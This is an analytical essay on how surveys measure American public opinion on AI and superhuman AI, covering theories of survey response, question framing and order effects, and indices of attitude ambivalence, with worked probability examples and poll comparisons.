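| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,397 | 55% more harm | Not offered | 34% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | 39% negative | 35% equal | 18% positive |
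| Ipsos, as reported by Roser | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" | – | 2% "extremely good" |

(The Ipsos row gives only the two strongest answers.)

All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. It is unlikely that five pollsters each slanted their questions enough to reverse the true balance, and guessing can't explain the imbalance either. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the American public leans negative on AI.

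The surveys agree much less on the size of that lean. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. In Gallup's survey, most respondents thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good.

Part of the difference probably comes from the middle answer. Quinnipiac's share for "more harm" was 16 points higher than Gallup's, but its share for "more good" was 25 points higher. Perhaps people who see equal harm and good lean towards "more good" when they have to choose. The comparison is rough, because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about people's own lives. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a forced choice splits people in the middle in the same proportions as everyone else. The 37% in the middle of Pew's survey could include indifferent people like Dale as well as torn ones like Ruth.

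The word "AI" also covers many things that people judge differently. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one. On personal privacy, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. Quinnipiac's respondents were almost evenly divided on health care, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good. People answering a general question have to decide how much weight to give each subject.

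### From a negative mood to a ban

Researchers distinguish a question's reliability from its validity, which is whether it measures what the person using the result wants to know. A question on concern about AI could be perfectly reliable and still be a poor guide to whether people want a ban on superhuman AI. Two surveys each asked their respondents about both their mood and their preferred policy.

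In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When given four options for what American AI companies should do, only 30% chose to have them stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to have them slow down. At least 43% of the sample (73 minus 30) were therefore concerned about human survival but did not choose the option to stop.

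The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters found that 56% were more concerned than excited about AI. Respondents then chose between pairs of policies, including a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. So at least 35% of respondents were more concerned than excited but did not choose the ban over standards.

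The poll used opt-in panels, so it would not have met Roser's standard, and its sponsor campaigns for AI regulation. The poll may also have made the safety standards more attractive by describing them as providing guardrails against AI that evades human control. Some voters may have thought the standards would achieve everything they wanted from a ban.

At least 42% of respondents chose the ban in one pair and not in the other. Stable preferences could explain this, since someone who ranks standards first, the ban second and no regulation last would give those answers every time. This supports the view that people have real preferences, but a single yes-or-no question about a ban can't reveal them, because some people will compare the ban with standards and others with no regulation.

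Mood can also understate support for restrictions. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, so at least 26% of respondents agreed without being more concerned than excited. A person can be enthusiastic about today's AI and still want that condition. However, the 82% comes from an agree-or-disagree question, a format prone to acquiescence bias, and the condition is much weaker than "never", which 30% chose in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey.

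## The view that answers sample from mixed considerations

Converse and Achen disagreed about how many people have opinions, but both assumed that a person with an opinion on an issue has one settled position. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people instead have reasons for both sides and work out an answer from whichever ones come to mind when the pollster asks.

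They drew on Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews with 28 people for her 1981 book on equality, *What's Fair?*. One interviewee, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people were undeserving, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He understood the question and had opinions about it, so neither a nonattitude nor vague wording explains his indecision.

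### How the theory works

Zaller and Feldman assumed that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, and that they answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. They also assumed that which considerations come to mind is partly random, though people are somewhat more likely to recall something they have thought about recently. Someone who often thinks about an issue may average many considerations, while someone hurrying through a questionnaire may answer from only one.

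Suppose Ruth has ten considerations about whether companies should build superhuman AI. Six are against it, including her fear of a catastrophe, and four are for it, including her hope of a cure for her father. When the pollster asks, three come to mind, with every set of three equally likely. She weighs them equally and says "no" if at least two are against.

There are 120 ways to pick three considerations from ten. In 20 of them all three are against, and in another 60 (15 × 4) two are against and one is for. The chance that Ruth says "no" is therefore 80/120, or 67%.

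If the survey has already asked her about human extinction, her fear of a catastrophe is certain to be one of the three. The other two come from the remaining nine, five against and four for. She says "yes" only if both are for, which happens in 6 of 36 combinations, so the chance of a "no" rises to 83%. If the earlier question was about curing disease instead, her hope of a cure is certain to be one of the three. She then says "no" only if both of the others are against, which happens in 15 of 36 combinations, or 42%.

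| Earlier questions in the survey | Combinations that give a "no" | Chance of a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related | 80 of 120 | 67% |
| Human extinction | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| Curing disease | 15 of 36 | 42% |
| Both | 5 of 8 | 63% |

Ruth holds the same ten considerations in every row. In a sample of people like her, one earlier question would reduce opposition to superhuman AI from a large majority to a minority. A real question would have a weaker effect, because it only makes a consideration more likely to come to mind.

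Her answers would also be unstable without any such prompting. If a pollster asks her twice, some months apart, and her mix of hopes and fears hasn't changed, she has a 56% chance of giving the same answer both times ((2/3)² + (1/3)²) and a 44% chance of switching sides. Among 1,000 people with Ruth's considerations, both polls would show about 67% opposed, but about 440 people would have switched between them.

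The 67% would also make opposition look firmer than it is, because each of these people leans only six to four against. The exaggeration grows as more considerations come to mind. With five, the chance of a "no" is 74%. If Ruth thought carefully enough to recall nine, she would always answer "no", because any nine of her considerations include at least five against, but she would be just as torn as before.

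### Why panel surveys cannot settle the matter

Zaller and Feldman gave an example of two people, one with 80% of her considerations on the liberal side of an issue and the other with 80% on the conservative side. If each answers from a single consideration, both will sometimes contradict themselves. But over many interviews, the first will give the liberal answer 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time.

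If half the public had an 80% chance of giving the liberal answer in any interview and the other half had a 20% chance, 68% of people would take the same side in two successive interviews (0.8² + 0.2²), close to the 13 in 20 that Converse found. A randomly chosen person would have a 0.34 chance of giving the liberal answer both times (half of 0.64 plus half of 0.04). Subtracting the 0.25 expected from unrelated answers leaves a covariance of 0.09, and dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.36, within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 in Converse's panel. The correlation would be just as high after four years as after two if people's considerations stayed the same.

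Mixed considerations would therefore also produce the pattern that Converse attributed to guessing and Achen to bad questions. Zaller and Feldman complained that "measurement error" was little more than another name for unexplained variation. To explain it, they had to find out what people were thinking when they answered.

### Asking people what came to mind

The data came from a 1987 pilot survey by the National Election Studies, which interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. The questions covered government guarantees of jobs and living standards, government services and spending, and aid to Black Americans.

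Interviewers asked a random half of the sample to answer each question in the usual way and then say exactly what had gone through their minds. They read the question to the other half but, before taking an answer, asked what came to mind about each side of it. On job guarantees, for example, they asked about the government making sure everyone had a good standard of living, and then about letting each person get ahead on their own. Trained coders recorded which side each remark favored.

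Zaller and Feldman counted people as ambivalent if, in either interview, they made remarks on both sides, said they were torn, or made a single remark that acknowledged both sides. Between 36% and 48% of people who explained themselves after answering showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue. Among those who talked before answering, about 75% did.

The 75% is probably too high as an estimate of how many people were torn. The interviewers had asked about each side in turn, which invites a remark in favor of each, and one remark on the other side was enough to count. The lower figures may be too low, because people who have just given an answer tend to mention the reasons that support it. (Later surveys have used rating scales to measure ambivalence more directly.)

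The correlation between the balance of people's remarks and their answers averaged about 0.70 when they explained themselves after answering and about 0.40 when they talked first. The lower figure is better evidence for the theory, since those people had no answer to justify yet. Zaller and Feldman accepted that neither correlation proved that the thoughts had caused the answers. Some psychologists believe that people usually form a judgment early, store it and later forget the reasons, in which case the thoughts they report need not match their answers.

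In May, one respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher favored cuts and said that government was too big, without mentioning education. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview.

Zaller and Feldman then tested whether people with mixed considerations changed their answers more often. For each person they calculated:

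consistency = |*L* − *C*| / (*L* + *C* + *A*)

Here *L*, *C* and *A* are the numbers of liberal, conservative and ambivalent remarks across both interviews. Someone whose remarks all pointed the same way scored 1, and someone evenly split scored 0. According to the theory, the first person should always repeat their answer and the second should repeat it half the time.

| When people gave their reasons | Same answer twice, evenly split remarks | Same answer twice, one-sided remarks |
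|---|---|---|
| After answering | 50–59% | 87–96% |
| Before answering | 54–63% | 73–88% |

(The ranges cover the three issues.)

The results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence for it than they look. Each evenly split group had between 7 and 16 people. The evidence in the top row is also partly circular, because someone who gives opposite answers in May and June and then explains each one will produce a mixed set of remarks. The bottom row is a fairer test, and the differences there are smaller. Zaller and Feldman blamed much of the shortfall on coding, since coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the cases that two of them checked.

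When Zaller and Feldman calculated consistency from a single interview, it hardly predicted whether people would change their answers. They concluded that people were often unaware of their own conflict, as the teacher seems to have been. If so, asking people in a poll on superhuman AI whether they feel torn will identify Ruth but miss others whose answers are just as changeable.

If answers based on more considerations are more reliable, making people stop and think should steady their answers, but this prediction failed. Among people who knew least about politics, the correlation between the May and June answers was lower for those who talked before answering, at 0.45 versus 0.68 on job guarantees and 0.53 versus 0.79 on aid to Black Americans. The comparison wasn't clean, because only the other half of the sample could say that they had no interest in an issue, and 38% of the least informed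 people in that half gave no opinion. But the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues have also found that explaining one's reasons can make stated attitudes worse predictors of behavior. They suggest that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words and neglect their feelings.

If respondents to Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey rated the arguments before giving their overall position, that position rests on more considerations than a quick answer would. However, Zaller and Feldman's failed prediction is a reason not to assume that it is more stable.

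### How framing works

On this account, a pollster or campaigner can change people's answers by changing which of their existing considerations they use, without teaching them anything new or changing their minds. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure rose to 73% when the survey first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, which most people favored. The earlier question presumably made people think about fairness.

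On this view, the answers of people with opposing considerations should be the easiest to change. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues tested this in 1989 by changing which questions came first. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important, answers shifted by 19 percentage points on average, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defense spending. Other people's answers did not shift. This is hard to reconcile with the nonattitude view, because the people whose answers shifted considered the issue very important.

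Zaller's own experiments had less consistent results. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990), changing the frame of a question changed the level of support on two of the four issues he tested. He also expected questions that spelled out a frame to produce steadier answers over time, because respondents would be thinking about the same things in each interview, but he found only modest evidence for this.

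A frame might also work by making a consideration count for more, even if it comes to mind no more often. In an experiment with local television news, people who watched a story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech were more tolerant of the Klan than those who watched one about public order. The stories changed how important viewers thought public order was, but not how readily the two ideas came to mind. Zaller and Feldman's theory gives every recalled consideration equal weight, so it doesn't fit this result unless it is amended. In Ruth's case, if the fear of a catastrophe counted three times as much as any other consideration but came to mind no more often, her chance of saying "no" would rise only from 67% to 72%.

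### When people hear both sides

Most framing experiments give each group one argument, but people following a public debate usually hear several. In 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault published experiments in which respondents heard an argument for one side, the other side or both. In one experiment, they asked whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. About 85% of respondents said yes when the question stressed free speech, compared with about 45% when it stressed the risk of violence. In another, they asked about government spending on the poor and mentioned either giving poor people a chance to get ahead or the higher taxes that would result.

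Hearing only one argument led many people to take a side at odds with their general political principles. Those who heard both mostly chose the side that matched their principles. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that earlier research had exaggerated how easily framing can manipulate the public.

In a 2007 study, Dennis Chong and James Druckman had people rate the strength of various arguments, then tested combinations of those arguments in two experiments, one about a proposal to limit urban growth and the other about a hate group's rally. In the urban growth experiment, the strong arguments were preserving open space (for the proposal) and economic costs (against it). The weak ones were building a sense of community (for) and doubts about voters' competence to decide (against). Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly canceled out, leaving opinion near that of people who had heard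 neither. When a strong argument was paired with a weak one on the other side, opinion moved toward the strong one, and repeating the weak one did not make it more persuasive.

The last row of the first table shows how canceling could work for Ruth. If the survey mentions both extinction and cures, her chance of saying "no" is 63%, close to the 67% when it mentions neither. This depends on the two arguments having equal force. If extinction is the stronger argument, a survey that presents both will produce more opposition than one that presents neither. That wouldn't necessarily make the survey biased, because people may have good reasons to find one argument stronger. But a pollster can pair a strong argument with a weak one and still describe the question as balanced.

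### The claim that questions create preferences

In Zaller and Feldman's account, respondents already hold a balance of considerations before anyone asks them a question. Some psychologists go further and argue that people often have no ranking of the options until a question makes them produce one, and that the form of the question partly determines the ranking. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed the main evidence for this view, which comes from asking for the same preference in two ways that should be equivalent.

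Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one such experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents. One bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when they set a price and on the chance of winning when they choose.

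The effect extends to public policy. In an experiment by Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Others saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% gave values that implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. Tversky and colleagues concluded that people give the most important feature more weight when they choose between options than when they state an exact trade-off.

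If this holds for superhuman AI, and people consider safety the most important feature, a forced-choice question will show more opposition than a question about how small the risk would have to be for them to accept the technology. Neither result would be the true one, and Slovic's work gives no reason to treat choices as real preferences and trade-offs as distortions.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the casino results. They used real incentives and ruled out a long list of other explanations, but the preference reversals persisted. Economists later eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. Respondents to a poll on superhuman AI don't make the same decision repeatedly, see its results or lose money for inconsistency.

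Slovic's view is compatible with steady answers over time, such as the correlation of 0.64 that Annenberg found between people's two answers on AI's impact, because the same question could lead people to construct the same preference every year. A better test is whether the same people reach the same verdict when pollsters ask in different formats. If they don't, Slovic's work suggests that pollsters should stop looking for a hidden preference and help people build one by a method they can defend.

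### What people pictured when asked about AI

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* applies the idea of mixed considerations to AI. On October 30, 2025, the group asked 500 American adults whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, a question it took from the polling company Ipsos. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured when they answered.

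Most people had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information. Of these, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of people had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. In that group, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Although the second group contained only about 180 people, the difference between the groups is too large to attribute to chance. Agreement was 31 points higher in the first group, with a margin of error of about 9 points. But the claim that people who thought about society were negative on balance is weakly supported. They leaned negative by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so they could have been evenly divided.

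Second Raven concluded that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers, and predicted that opinion would turn against AI as more people considered its effects on society. The study shows only a correlation. Nobody assigned people at random to think about individuals or society, and people who already disliked AI may be more likely to think about lost jobs. The interviewer also asked respondents for their thoughts after they had answered, so some may have been looking for reasons to justify their answers. A pollster could test the causal claim by first asking a random half of a sample about AI's effects on society.

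Second Raven also claimed that its results explain why Ipsos found Americans evenly split on AI in 2025 while Pew found far more concern than excitement. It asked only the Ipsos question, so it has no evidence of what people picture when they answer Pew's. Its respondents were also much more positive than those of Ipsos, who split 42% to 41%. And the question was about AI products and services, which people can judge from experience, unlike superhuman AI.

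### Whether any result could count against the theory

Critics can fairly object that Zaller and Feldman's theory fits almost any result. If an earlier question changes people's answers, defenders can say it brought a new consideration to mind, and if it doesn't, they can say people's considerations must all have been on one side. When extra thought failed to make answers more reliable, Zaller and Feldman suggested that it had brought an unrepresentative set of considerations to mind, though they acknowledged that they came up with this explanation after seeing the data.

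In 1986, a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among Black Americans at 37%, and a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards put it at 23%. The *Post* had used Black interviewers, who told respondents that the survey was about the views of Black Americans. Some respondents may have hidden their approval to avoid embarrassment. Zaller and Feldman proposed instead that the interviewers had made race a more prominent consideration. The poll results alone can't show which explanation is right.

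The theory also doesn't account well for people who settled a question long ago and remember their verdict. Zaller later accepted that the model in his 1992 book about public opinion explains attitudes that follow political leaders but overlooks others that are harder to shape. People could hold some of these harder-to-shape attitudes about superhuman AI, since neither party has an established position for them to follow.

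The objection is much weaker if researchers measure people's considerations before the test. A pollster could ask a sample to list their reasons for and against building superhuman AI, then poll them a month later, starting with a question about either extinction or curing disease, chosen at random. The answers of people with mixed lists should then shift much more than those of people with one-sided lists. If both groups shifted equally, Zaller and Feldman would be wrong about why question order matters. The shift should also mostly disappear in a third interview without the extra question. If it persisted, the question would have changed what people think and not just what comes to mind.

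Unlike its two rivals, the theory also predicts that people with evenly balanced considerations will keep switching sides even if they know a lot about AI, care deeply about it and answer a question that specifies exactly what companies would build and under what controls. Converse's model implies that people this informed and interested would rarely switch, and Achen's implies that the clearer question would stop most of the switching. If these people gave the same answer every time, they would have a settled view of superhuman AI despite their mixed feelings, and a forced-choice poll would record it correctly.

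## How many people see strong reasons on both sides

The competing accounts differ on how common people like Ruth should be. She hopes superhuman AI will cure her father and fears it will cause a catastrophe. If most poll answers reflect no attitude, people like her should be rare, and most of those who agree with arguments on both sides should have hardly thought about AI. If respondents answer by sampling from mixed considerations, people like her should be common, even among the well informed. Achen's account is compatible with either result, because someone can see good reasons on both sides and still have a settled position.

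A single scale from "bad" to "good" can't test these predictions, because both Ruth and the indifferent Dale could choose the middle.

### Separate ratings of the good and the bad

In 1972, the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in two. Respondents consider only the positive side of something, ignore the negative side, and rate how positive they are. Then they do the reverse. Kaplan added the positive rating *P* to the negative rating *N* and subtracted the difference between them:

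(*P* + *N*) − |*P* − *N*|

This score always equals twice the weaker rating. It separates Ruth from Dale but gives Dale the same score as someone who sees a great deal of harm in superhuman AI and almost no good.

Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published an alternative in 1995, which researchers call the Griffin index:

(*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|

The first part measures how strong the two evaluations are on average, and the second subtracts points for any imbalance between them. Suppose Ruth rates both the good and the bad in superhuman AI at 9 out of 10, Dale rates both at 1, and Marian, who firmly opposes it, rates the good at 1 and the bad at 9.

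| Respondent | Positive | Negative | Kaplan | Griffin | Gradual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (ambivalent) | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 10.8 |
| Dale (indifferent) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Marian (one-sided) | 1 | 9 | 2 | −3 | −4.0 |

The Griffin index gives all three different scores, but an average of the scores can mislead. The average would be 3 if half a sample answered like Ruth and half like Marian, but also if everyone rated both sides at 3 and nobody felt strongly about either. A pollster therefore needs to report how many people score above some cutoff, and none of the formulas specifies that cutoff.

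The formula in the table's last column comes from *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* (Priester and Petty, 1996). Priester and Petty asked 323 psychology students to separately rate the positive and negative sides of topics ranging from legalized abortion to White Castle hamburgers, and to say how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt about each one. When students gave the weaker side a very low rating, they felt less conflicted the higher they rated the stronger side. Once the weaker side's rating rose above 1, the stronger side's rating no longer made a clear difference.

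If *W* is the weaker rating and *S* the stronger one, their formula in the version that Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, used is:

5*W*^0.4 − *S*^(1/*W*)

The ratings have to start at 1, because the formula divides by *W*. As *W* grows, the second term shrinks towards 1 and *S* has little effect on the score. Someone who rates the good in superhuman AI at 5 and the bad at 10 gets 2.5 on the Griffin index, half the score of someone who rates both at 5. Priester and Petty's formula gives these two people 7.9 and 8.1, so they count as almost equally ambivalent. The choice of formula could matter a lot for superhuman AI, since a person can have moderate hopes for it and an extreme fear of extinction.

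For most other purposes the formulas agree closely. Riketta gave 100 German students four adjectives describing an imaginary person and varied how many were negative. Scores from every formula were highest when two adjectives were positive and two were negative. However, the number of negative adjectives explained only 12% to 21% of the variation in scores, so the scores also contained a lot of noise. Separate positive and negative ratings still seem to be the best available approach. *Ambivalence about Social Welfare* compared four measures in a 2004 survey of Florida residents, and one that required such ratings performed best.

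### Being mixed and feeling torn

Scores calculated from separate ratings are only loosely related to how torn people say they feel. In Priester and Petty's study, the correlation between calculated and felt ambivalence ranged from 0.36 to 0.44, depending on the formula, so the two measures shared at most about 19% of their variation.

Part of the gap is noise, but the two measures also capture different things. People can feel torn because they have to make a decision soon, because someone they respect disagrees with them, or because they suspect there are facts they haven't heard. They can also hold opposing views without noticing, like the teacher in Zaller and Feldman's study who wanted more government spending in May and cuts in June. Asking people whether they feel torn about superhuman AI would miss some who are ambivalent and count some with one-sided opinions who worry that they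 don't know enough.

### Telling ambivalence from uncertainty

Joyce doesn't know whether engineers could control a superhuman AI, and she would have a firm view if she did. In the 1990s, the political scientists Michael Alvarez and John Brehm developed a way to distinguish uncertainty like hers from ambivalence like Ruth's without asking people how they feel. Their method measures how much answers vary among people whose beliefs and backgrounds would lead a researcher to expect the same answer.

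In Alvarez and Brehm's model, the probability that a person says "no" is Φ(*m*/*s*), where *m* is how far the person's beliefs lean towards "no", *s* is the spread of their possible answers around that position, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They let *s* vary from person to person, whereas the standard version, called probit, uses the same *s* for everyone. If *m* and *s* are both 1, the person has an 84% chance of saying "no". If *m* stays at 1, the chance falls to 69% when *s* is 2 and to 60% when *s* is 4.

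They then estimated what widens or narrows the spread. If people are uncertain, those with more information should have a narrower spread. If people are ambivalent, the spread should be wider among those whose values conflict, and more information should not narrow it, because information can add reasons on both sides.

In a 1995 paper on when abortion should be legal, Alvarez and Brehm concluded that many Americans were ambivalent, because conflict between their core values made their answers less predictable. In *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (1997), they examined four policy choices and several beliefs that might pull people in opposite directions, including individualism, authoritarianism and stereotypes about Black Americans. This time they attributed the variability in answers to uncertainty rather than ambivalence. One attitude, which researchers call modern racism,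 predicted people's choices better than the other beliefs did.

The racial policy result is a warning for polls on AI. People can disagree bitterly about an issue that has strong arguments on both sides, even when few of them are torn themselves.

The method infers each person's spread from how badly the model predicts the answers of similar people, so if the model leaves out an important belief, the resulting error can look like ambivalence. R Documentation's *AbortionAmbivalence* lists two reanalyses of the abortion data, one on numerical accuracy and the other on how to interpret the model. Attempts to reproduce published results of this kind have failed because of errors in printed formulas, undocumented settings and inaccurate statistical software. The conclusion about abortion is plausible, but the exact estimates are less certain.

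### Whether ambivalent people change their answers

If ambivalent people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, they should change their answers more often than other people do. Studies of this have had mixed results, and *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) offers a partial explanation. It uses a telephone survey that asked Florida voters in early 1999, and again in June, whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. Of the 418 people who answered both times, 25% changed their answer in some way, and 10% switched sides.

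People who reported more mixed feelings about abortion were more likely to change, but mainly if they were also confident in their views. Among those who most strongly agreed that their views were "absolutely correct", each step up a five-point scale of mixed feelings multiplied the odds of a change by about 1.5. Among people who were much less certain than average, mixed feelings made no clear difference.

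A person can be both certain and ambivalent, because someone who has thought hard about an issue can be sure that both sides have a point. Luttrell and colleagues suggest that confidence makes people trust whichever reaction comes to mind and answer accordingly. People who felt torn also changed their answers more, whether or not they were certain. Because each interview included only one abortion question, the researchers couldn't tell how many people had really changed their minds.

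Ambivalence also seems to weaken the link between what people say and what they do, but not by much. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2022) cites a review of six studies that found a small average effect. In the paper's own study, 477 British adults answered three monthly surveys about precautions against COVID-19, such as wearing face coverings. Those who felt conflicted had less stable attitudes, and their attitudes were poorer predictors of whether they took the precautions. But the difference in prediction was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other features of the attitudes.

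In this study, a calculated ambivalence score did worse than felt conflict. The score predicted instability only when the researchers tested it by itself, and it did not clearly weaken the link with behavior. But it compared people's thoughts with their feelings (a mask can seem useful but feel unpleasant), which is narrower than comparing everything good with everything bad.

These results moderately support Zaller and Feldman's theory. But most ambivalent people probably give the same answer when asked twice about an issue as familiar as abortion, so the results don't justify discarding their answers.

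### Reasons for and against superhuman AI

The most relevant evidence on superhuman AI comes from the 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, in which 64% of adults said it should never be developed, or not until it is safe. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate six possible benefits as reasons to develop superhuman AI and six possible risks as reasons not to. Of the respondents, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to.

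The firm's published results don't show how many people gave both answers, but the totals imply a minimum. Scientific progress was called a good reason by 67% of adults, and 66% called extinction a good reason against. Only the 33% who didn't accept the first reason could have accepted the second alone, so at least 33% of adults accepted both.

If *a*% of respondents give one answer and *b*% give another, at least (*a* + *b* − 100)% must give both, or 0% if that number is negative. The maximum is the smaller of *a*% and *b*%. The same calculation works for each of Bryson Gillette's knowledge groups.

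| Knowledge of AI's abilities | Science a good reason to develop | Extinction a good reason not to | Minimum who said both | Maximum who said both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 67% | 66% | 33% | 66% |
| High (24% of sample) | 69% | 79% | 48% | 69% |
| Moderate (61%) | 67% | 65% | 32% | 65% |
| Low (15%) | 59% | 48% | 7% | 48% |

At least 48% of the high-knowledge group accepted both reasons, and at most 48% of the low-knowledge group did. Apart from sampling error of about 5 points for each group, people who knew more about AI must therefore have been at least as likely to accept both. They were probably much more likely to, since the low-knowledge group would reach 48% only if everyone in it who worried about extinction also valued scientific progress.

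Low-knowledge respondents can't have made up more than about a fifth of the people who accepted both reasons, which counts against the nonattitude view. The evidence would be stronger if the knowledge test hadn't favored people who were already worried about AI.

The totals also show that many opponents of superhuman AI see something to gain from it. Since 64% of adults were "not bought in" and 67% called scientific progress a good reason to develop it, at least 31% fell into both groups. That is nearly half of the 64% who wanted to stop or delay the technology, and the actual share could be much higher.

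High-knowledge respondents were also less likely to take an "ambiguous" position on superhuman AI (13%, compared with 20% of low-knowledge respondents). Seeing good reasons on both sides evidently didn't stop people from reaching a position. That fits Achen's view that an answer can reflect a settled preference, though one survey can't show whether these people would take the same position again.

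### How much of the overlap is real conflict

Some of the overlap could come from acquiescence, since respondents could call every reason a good one, and those who did so out of habit would count as accepting both sides. If a share *h* of the sample did this, the minimum share of adults who accepted both reasons on their merits would fall to 33% − *h*. That minimum would be 13% if 20% of the sample approved out of habit, and zero if a third did.

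The answers about expert-level AI suggest that a habit of agreeing with every reason can't be the whole explanation. Among high-knowledge respondents, 91% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, and 72% called the risk of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways a good reason not to, so at least 63% must have said both. But only 54% called creating new institutions for cooperation a good reason, so at most 54% can have agreed with every reason. At least 9% therefore accepted both the benefit and the risk but not every reason. A weaker habit of agreeing with most reasons could still explain some of their answers.

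The wording may also have hidden some of the overlap. Respondents rated each risk from a "very good" to a "very bad" reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called human extinction a bad reason. Some of them presumably thought extinction was too unlikely to matter. Others may have meant that extinction would be bad, in which case their answer recorded the opposite of their view. If that mistake was more common among people who knew little about AI, the true overlap in that group was higher than the table shows.

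A more basic problem is that people can accept a reason on each side without being ambivalent. Ambivalence means strong evaluations on both sides, but the 67% and 66% include people who called a reason only "somewhat good". The survey also supplied the reasons, and a person can agree that extinction would be a good reason not to build something while thinking its chance is close to zero. Marian might agree that scientific progress is a good reason and still give it almost no weight. At least 33% of people accept both arguments, but the share who are as torn as Ruth could be much smaller.

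### Separate ratings of AI's risks and benefits

In a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, the share who could be counted as seeing strong reasons on both sides depended heavily on the cutoff for "strong". Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked separate questions about how risky and how beneficial AI in general would be for society.

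| Rating of AI for society | Risky | Beneficial | Minimum who said both | Maximum who said both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least "somewhat" | 85.6% | 75.0% | 60.6% | 75.0% |
| "Mostly" or "very" | 48.6% | 25.5% | 0% | 25.5% |

Most Americans therefore see at least some risk and some benefit in AI. But the share who see a lot of both could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter. If people's ratings of risk and benefit were unrelated, it would be about 12%. Probably a minority of Americans are strongly ambivalent about AI, but a group of that size could easily determine whether a poll finds a majority.

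A moderate rating of AI's benefits doesn't show how a person sees its risks. If ambivalence means inner conflict, then Eom and colleagues are mistaken to interpret the large number of "somewhat beneficial" answers as a sign of it.

In the questions on morality, about 27% of respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits. Someone who means this could rate both the benefits and the risks very highly and get a high score on the Griffin index without being torn, because the benefits don't count in their decision. The index assumes that people weigh the good against the bad, but some may treat the matter as one of principle.

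Questions about only the balance of positive and negative effects can't identify ambivalent people. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 27% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be equally positive and negative, while 47% expected mostly or entirely negative effects and 16% mostly or entirely positive ones. The 27% could include people who are torn, people who are indifferent, or both.

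Balance questions also obscure why opinions change. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. People who changed their minds may have come to see more harm, less good or both. The headline of YouGov's article on a September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), suggests that people remain hopeful despite growing concern. If so, the shift towards "more harm" could include people who are becoming more ambivalent.

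Psychologists have developed questionnaires that could measure this for each person. Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway introduced the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale in 2020. It has 12 positive and 8 negative statements and scores each set separately. A shorter questionnaire by Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues uses five statements to measure acceptance and fear of AI, including that AI will benefit humankind and that it will destroy humankind. A researcher could put a respondent's two scores on the same scale and enter them into the Griffin index. Both questionnaires are about AI in general, so a high index score would not show that the person is ambivalent about superhuman AI.

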